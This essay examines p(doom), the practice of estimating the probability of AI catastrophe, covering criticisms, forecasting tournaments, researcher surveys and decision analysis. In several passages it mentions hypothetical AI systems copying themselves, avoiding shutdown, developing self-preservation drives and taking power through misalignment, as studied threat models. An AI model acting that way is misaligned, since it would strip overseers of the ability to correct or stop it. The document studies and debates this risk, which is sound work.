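Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Some forecasters belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about existential risk. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveying such groups to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists, since most of them are theists and most philosophers aren't.

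This is a good reason not to treat a specialist majority as independent confirmation. It is weaker evidence that the majority is wrong, because a convincing argument would also draw people into a field. Selection can also lower the estimates in surveys of AI developers, since people who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside.

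They also argue that scoring rules reward high estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no number of good forecasts can offset. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of their plausible range. They state this more accurately in a footnote, where they say the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, while the median may be closer to what people intuitively think of as their belief.

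The mean and median risk can be far apart. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and for each of them a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 50%, so the overall probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the median risk is only 0.81%, the result when two steps have the high value and two have the low one. About two-thirds of the 6.25% comes from the 1-in-16 possibility that all four have the high value, which makes the risk 66%. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that when people multiply several uncertain probabilities, a single low value makes the result low, so worlds with little risk are more likely than intuition suggests.

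By the ordinary rules of probability, 6.25% is still the forecaster's credence in a catastrophe, so it isn't an exaggeration. The claim that scoring inflates estimates therefore fails, at least for forecasters who report their mean. The claim about selection is plausible but unproven. Someone who hears 6.25% may still wrongly picture a moderately dangerous world, when the forecaster thinks the world is probably quite safe but might be extremely dangerous.

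### Reasons a government can give

The last premise is Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify restricts everyone who would have used them, so it has to be able to explain why. If its explanation is that forecasters said 10%, it still has to explain how they knew.

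In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI risk estimates have no meaningful foundation and that restrictions need a justification people can't reasonably reject. They cited the reaction to a proposed AI safety law in California as evidence, because some opponents had no commercial interest and didn't accept the law's premises. In September 2025, they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were expanding their framework into a book for 2027.

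In the April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may turn out to be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and more measurements showed whether it would hit. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, but not nuclear war, because no observation now could reveal whether a war will break out. But the 2% was a valid probability given the measurements available at the time, and it was better supported than a p(doom) because it came from known measurement errors. The distinction therefore adds little to the original complaint about missing evidence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes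 much of the rest of the essay, including its claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in the 2024 essay that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, asked how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Hickman made the same point by asking how much restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and it has no reference class or tested theory behind it either.

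Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle about who must argue first, but it can't show that the risk is low. Some people also reject the principle when the stakes are high enough. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, argues that even a 1% chance that we will develop technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions. His argument requires only a rough lower limit on the risk, though someone still has to justify the 1%.

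The part of the premise that remains is that both sides must give reasons. A government that restricts AI needs to explain how a catastrophe could happen and what evidence suggests it might. A government that relies on AI being safe needs to explain why it expects AI to be safe.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who finds 10% too precise and "I don't know" too vague can give a range, such as 1% to 20%. Philosophers and statisticians call this imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief as all the probabilities the evidence leaves open, rather than one. The range for a fair coin is just 50%, while the range for a coin that might be heavily biased either way might be 10% to 90%. Alexander would say 50% for both coins and leave the listener to ask about the evidence, but with ranges the listener can see the difference without asking.

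Even one person's published estimates can differ. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) cites two of Alexander's estimates, one in five and one in three. Reading much into the gap between them would be a mistake.

Evidence changes a range by moving both ends. Suppose someone starts at 1% to 20% and then learns something that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds at each end go up fivefold, from 1:99 to 5:99 and from 1:4 to 5:4. The new range is about 5% to 56%, which is wider than before even though the person has learned something. A person who starts at 0% to 100%, in the hope of assuming nothing, can never learn anything, because no evidence of this kind moves a probability away from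 0% or 100%. A useful range has to exclude some probabilities from the start, and the forecaster must justify excluding them.

A range can also fail to settle a decision when one policy is better at the low end and another at the high end. A comment on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends handling this situation with methods designed to find choices that work acceptably under many different assumptions.

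Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on a range when they advise governments to choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and that help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asked which range they meant. Englander asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against trusting a figure of 10%, but the lack of evidence for that figure also prevents them from ruling it out.

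## What forecasters and surveys have estimated

Researchers have kept collecting estimates despite these doubts. The estimates show how much informed people disagree and how much their answers depend on the question asked, but they can't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers, who included Tetlock, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. They could earn money by persuading others and by predicting their forecasts (the reciprocal scoring described above).

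The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. Both groups also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, with medians of 12% for the AI experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. The AI experts' extinction median was thus a quarter of their catastrophe median, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. The two groups had similar views on how often such a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and differed mainly on how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe.

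People within each group also disagreed about the probability of extinction. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts put it at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero and a quarter put it at 1% or more.

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they may not have been typical of their field. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks may take them more seriously than those who decline. The superforecasters' weakness was that they had earned their reputations on questions that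 resolve within about two years.

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already thought, as people may do when their forecasts won't be scored for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

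The format may also explain some of the deadlock. One participant said afterwards that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss the subject, and another recalled that they usually waited more than a week for feedback and forgot the argument in the meantime.

Participants who predicted others' forecasts most accurately gave lower risk estimates than the rest. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are accurate, because someone with typical views can score well by assuming that other people share them.

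### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excluded a future in which AI ruled a large and prosperous humanity.

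The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Nor does disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. If only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing by these figures gives a rough conditional probability for each group:

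Sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Worried group: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The groups differed on how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

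The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. Some of the dispute is evidently about timing, but this question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so it is unclear which change brought the estimates together.

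Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. They started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out when humans arrived. After eight weeks of argument, the two groups had not agreed on how to choose between these reference classes.

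### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters made the worst misses on AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this question and three others on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

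Underestimating AI progress affects the risk estimate, which might seem a reason to trust the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. When the superforecasters supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose more than fourfold, from about 0.2% to 1%, but that is still a third of the experts' figure.

Across the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts had been too hopeful about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low estimates, so we can't yet tell from these results who is right about extinction.

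More questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance.

### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Some of them received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a broader outcome than the one in the tournament's extinction question.

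| What would cause the event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Reports often quote only one of the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, gives only the mean, 14.4%, although half the respondents said 5% or less. It also calls the figure extinction risk, although the question covered disempowerment too.

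In the second row, the median probability that people's inability to control AI destroys humanity was 10%, twice the median for the broader event that AI advances destroy humanity, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if everyone's beliefs were consistent and the groups were comparable, the broader question would have had at least as high a median. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference between the means is 3.2 points, about 2.7 times its standard error, and a smaller survey in 2022 had found the same two medians.

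Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more probable than a general claim that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. Some respondents may instead have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated how likely disaster would be in that case. A higher estimate would then be logically consistent. Either way, mentioning control raised the estimates, so people who want to replace p(doom) with talk of loss of control can't assume that the new wording will leave estimates unchanged.

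The deadline in the third row made little difference. Researchers may think most of the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

Most respondents were optimistic despite the median of 5%. When a separate question asked them to assume that AI would eventually outperform people at every task, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

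Narayanan and Kapoor point to non-response bias, since researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that small changes in wording also affected other answers. The medians were stable between 2022 and 2023, which shows that the questions measure something consistently, but not that researchers' beliefs are accurate.

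### How far wording and selection can move an answer

The largest wording effect comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed them examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

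The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its results can't show which mattered more. A person who thinks extinction "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% on a percentage scale because those look like the small numbers available. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still change the results dramatically. The tournament's background material may also have anchored participants, because it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%.

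Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the broad question from Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the audience's median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Any of several differences could have raised the number. People who attend an event on AI and existential risk are not a random sample. The organisers also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development and had respondents choose from ranges instead of writing in a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

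*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some must have agreed with both statements.

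The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would improve the debate. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes anyone worried. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

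### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

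Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose forecasters are AI systems. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The 2022 tournament, the panel and the AI systems all forecast roughly the same event, so their figures are comparable.

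| Chance that AI kills more than about 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | under 0.5% | under 5% | – |

In 2026, experts who assumed rapid AI progress gave almost the same figures for 2050 and 2100 as a different group had given in 2022 without that assumption. The medians had not risen, even though AI had progressed faster over those four years than most forecasters expected. The AI systems' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have learned from text that includes the earlier forecasts.

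The experts' overall estimate depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who gave the median answers, and thought the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely with nothing in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. The panel's answers to an earlier question about the scenarios are hard to use as probabilities here, because the question asked members to predict how others would judge AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader objected that it had not made this clear.

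The choice of event matters even more in a study by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT, who surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trends. With practical safeguards in place, the number fell to five. According to the University of Queensland (2026), "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a wave of fraud could qualify if losses exceeded $100 billion. These much higher figures are therefore not directly comparable with the estimate of 1% by 2030.

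Even so, the two expert groups may not agree. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one such catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The institute's experts gave only a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, even though their period ran to 2050. The risks are surely not independent, since one disaster could count under several headings, and the institute's definition doesn't cover the collapse of democracy. But people rating 24 dangers one at a time may also not have checked what their answers implied together.

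### What individuals mean by their figures

Newspapers quote well-known people's estimates more often than median estimates. The table below lists some of these individual estimates, with the event and the time span or condition where the person specified them.

| Person | Figure | Event | Time span or condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | 2026 |
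| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | doom | if people create superintelligence | 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | doom | none reported | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 2025 |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | AI destroys all humans | before 2100 | 2024 |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none reported | 2024 |
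| Paul Christiano | 46% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | existential catastrophe from AI | 2021 to 2120 | 2020 |

LeCun clearly disagrees with Christiano, but many of the other estimates in the table are compatible. For example, if Irving's "doom" means that everyone dies, someone could accept both Irving's 50% and Hubinger's figure by believing that superintelligence has slightly more than a 20% chance of arriving and having its effect within ten years.

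Lists of p(doom) figures usually leave out the conditions and dates attached to the original statements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, at 50%. In 2022 Karnofsky had written only that, supposing transformative AI came very soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The midpoint of that range is 50%, but Karnofsky was rejecting confident answers, not giving his own estimate. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is still listed at 5% to 50%, a range that comes from a 2011 interview.

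A few people explain how they reach their estimates. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful systems have goals that spare humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail, so they calculate its probability by multiplying four numbers, each the chance that one protection fails given that the earlier ones have failed. They define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI rules politically but people still run their own lives, which they call mere loss of control. Their estimate covers a span of a few thousand years.

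Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these protections to rule out a significant risk. How much confidence that takes depends on what counts as significant. If each protection has an even chance of failing, the risk is about 6%. Someone who thinks each has about a 68% chance of working even when the earlier ones have failed, which is not an extreme view, would put the risk at about 1%. To put it at one in a million, they would need to think each chance is about 97%.

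## Whether the number helps anyone decide

Even if a forecaster had good grounds for a p(doom) of 10%, people would still have to decide what to do about it. Gowers put off reading about extinction risk partly because he feared what he would have to do if the arguments convinced him. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. A high number can be a reason to spend time on the subject, but it doesn't show which efforts would help.

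His figure of eight million lives saved in expectation comes from a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, so it is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The level does matter if a precaution removes a share of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a precaution costs 0.5 units, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, then:

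Expected benefit = 0.1 × p × 100 = 10p

The precaution is worth taking when 10p is greater than 0.5, that is, when p is above 5%. The table shows what three people would conclude about this precaution and about two equally effective alternatives, one cheaper and one more expensive.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Worth 0.005 units? | Worth 0.5 units? | Worth 5 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
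| 0.1% | 0.01 | yes | no | no |
| 10% | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 90% | 9 | yes | yes | yes |

If the precaution costs 0.5 units, the people at 10% and 90% both want it, so their disagreement about the probability doesn't affect the decision. The person at 0.1% doesn't want it at that cost. If it costs little enough, all three want it, and if it costs 5 units, only the person at 90% does.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates how much spending different levels of risk would justify. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk from AI, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Even so, a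 1% risk of extinction over ten years would justify spending 15.8% of GDP every year to reduce it, without giving any weight to future generations. At a risk of 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Below about 0.24%, it is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to justify spending it.

Jones starts with a conservative range of risks, from 0% to 2%. Putting much higher risks into the same equation gives spending of about 40% of GDP for a 10% risk and about 60% for a 90% risk. No country would spend that much, but the comparison shows that people who put the risk at 10% and 90% would disagree less with each other about how much to spend than with someone who put it at 0.1%, who would spend nothing.

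All of this assumes that the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. According to Gilson (2026), the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was negligible or the spending was ineffective. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% has no reason to pay for precautions if they think none would help.

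### Why people with the same number can disagree

The threshold also depends on what people value. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a government acting for everyone's benefit should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In one scenario, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the government discounts the future at 3% a year. The government should then accept a risk of up to 45% under the common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. It should accept only up to 0.28% if well-being instead approaches a ceiling, so that even enormous wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore make opposite choices about building AI even if they agreed on all the facts.

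The acceptable risk also depends on whether AI improves medicine. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) finds that people whose well-being levels off in this way should accept a risk of 2% or less for growth alone, but as much as 25% if AI also halved death rates. To people who care only about staying alive, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that for people alive today even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. People who also care about the generations that extinction would prevent will accept much less risk.

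Political principles also affect how much danger people think would justify controlling AI. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* takes the not very libertarian view that stopping people from building something dangerous doesn't require extraordinary circumstances. It also suggests that some people's policy views may push their p(doom) above 90%, because they feel they can't support controlling AI unless it is uniquely dangerous.

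### One useful bit

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asks his guests for their p(doom) and defends the habit. He grants that if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time, but more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of useful information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely, but he considers that bit important.

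The threshold example supports him up to a point. For a single precaution, one bit is enough, because it shows which side of the 5% line a person is on. But the line has to be in the right place. Shapira's best example is a debate about banning superintelligence, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gave a figure above 90%, and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave one below 0.1%. Both figures are outside the range of 10% to 90%, so a yes-or-no question about that range would put the two opponents in the same group.

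Shapira also thinks that the two men's policies follow from their numbers, and that if both moved to 25% they would start proposing similar rules. The transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* gives reasons to doubt this, because much of Ball's case was about the harm regulation could do. He argued that requiring approval in advance locks in mistaken assumptions. He thinks American drug regulation has done this by testing medicines on large populations when many diseases need personal treatment. He also feared that licensing AI could help a small group hold on to power and might make AI less safe.

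Suppose, in the example's units, that Tegmark puts the downside of a licensing system at 0.5 and Ball puts it at 5. If both put p(doom) at 25%, the benefit would be 2.5 units, so Tegmark would still want the system and Ball would still oppose it. If Ball is right that licensing could increase the danger, no p(doom) would be high enough to justify it.

The enormous gap between Tegmark's and Ball's p(doom) mattered less when they discussed a narrow rule that would impose little burden. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he wouldn't support a law that made the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but it wouldn't particularly worry him. He was worried about a regulator with a wider remit, which might block a useful model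 because it would put people out of work.

The figures were also unreliable. Ball said "0.01% or something like that", which Shapira repeated as 0.1%. Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. His figure was for AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark's was for losing control of AI. Still, the exchange made clear that Tegmark was far more worried than Ball.

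*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using the number in this rough way. Its writer might ask someone who works at a leading AI company for their p(doom). If the answer is 80%, the two can go straight to what a person in that job should do. If it is below 1%, the writer assumes the person probably doesn't know the arguments, and explains them. Either answer leads to the question "why?". The writer admits the number adds little to a conversation between people who already know the subject.

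This is a sensible way to start a conversation, but the assumption about low answers is risky. Ball knew the arguments and had reasons for rejecting them. Someone else might say 1% because they find the arguments convincing and expect governments to act on them. The writer's own figure of 80% also depends on what governments might do, since most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

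### The charge of fatalism

A p(doom) includes a guess about what people will choose to do. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) takes the risk very seriously but thinks this guess makes the concept badly misleading. In his view, some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades, and others would make it extremely unlikely. He grew frustrated with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their decisions couldn't change the outcome. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", a concept that can lead people into mistakes just by being used.

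Other critics add that stating a forecast can help make it come true. If the head of an AI company announces that competitors will never slow down, the competitors will conclude that this company doesn't intend to slow down either.

Defenders reply that people routinely make forecasts about things they can influence. Citizens at war ask whether their country will win, and the question makes sense even though the answer depends on how hard they fight. Defenders add that few people can change the probability of doom by much. For most people, the difference between the best and the worst they could do is probably less than 0.01 percentage points. A private person who says "20%" has therefore already roughly accounted for their own choices.

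This answers the claim that such a forecast is meaningless, but it doesn't make the forecast a good guide to action. By Gowers's arithmetic, lowering the risk by even 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, and a person who looks only at the 20% will miss this. The reply also applies only to individuals. A government that can sign or refuse a treaty might change the risk by many percentage points, as might the few companies that build the most capable systems. Voters and employees can change it by acting together, even when none of them could alone. The people in charge of a company or a country are partly predicting their own behaviour when they give a single p(doom).

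### A probability for each policy

They can avoid this by giving a separate probability for each thing they might do. In the earlier example of a treaty on superintelligence, a person put the chance of an AI takeover at 6% with the treaty and 38% without it, or 30% overall. Someone else might think the treaty would achieve nothing and put the risk at 30% either way. If a takeover would do 100 units of harm, the first person should accept up to 32 units of harm to get the treaty and the second should accept none, even though their overall figures are the same.

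In general, a person choosing between policies should look for the one with the lowest total:

Cost of the policy + (probability of catastrophe under that policy × cost of catastrophe)

The overall p(doom) doesn't appear in this sum. It is the average risk across all the policies, weighted by how likely each policy is, and someone choosing a policy has no use for it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates of this kind. He describes several levels of effort to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, and 75% under Plan E, which involves almost no dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company works on safety with limited computing power and very little institutional support. Although Plan A may be the safest, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, because the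 choice of where to work depends on how much difference a person can make.

Using conditional probabilities resolves Nielsen's objection, because they estimate the risk under each choice. But these estimates are still guesses, and the decision depends on the difference between two of them. Someone has to be able to tell 10% from 9% to know that a precaution removes a tenth of a 10% risk.

There is also a trap in the word "given". Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, and that governments sign a treaty only if it does, and then only half the time. If AI is dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a treaty and 60% without one. If AI isn't dangerous, there is no catastrophe. A forecaster who learns that governments have signed the treaty should put the risk at 20%. A forecaster who learns that they haven't should also say 20%, because the lack of a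 treaty makes it more likely that AI is safe:

P(catastrophe given no treaty) = (0.25 × 0.6) / 0.75 = 0.2

The treaty seems to make no difference, although it cuts the risk by two-thirds whenever there is one. Governments deciding whether to sign need to ask what the treaty would cause, rather than what they would learn from news of it.

### Knowing how it would happen

A probability can be accurate and still leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know. Harford takes an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios*. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even if the forecast was exactly right, they couldn't have learned from it that customers would want laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes.

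Similarly, two people might both put the risk from AI at 10%, one because terrorists could use it to design a pathogen and the other because a misaligned system could take power. The first would want laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material, while the second would want better ways to detect and shut down a misaligned system. Harford's example is a reason not to rely on the total, but it isn't a reason to reject forecasting, since separate forecasts for each kind of machine would have helped the planners a great deal.

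Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with the term p(doom), makes a similar complaint about it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen, and that people use the number socially like an astrological sign. He wants probabilities that are conditional on what people do. He suggests that people who want to exchange informative statements ask one another for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that would prevent extinction.

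One reader answered that if AGI needs far more computing power than today's best models, they would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, the reader thinks there may be no policy that works. The reader's hopes therefore depend on how expensive AGI is to build, which a p(doom) wouldn't have shown.

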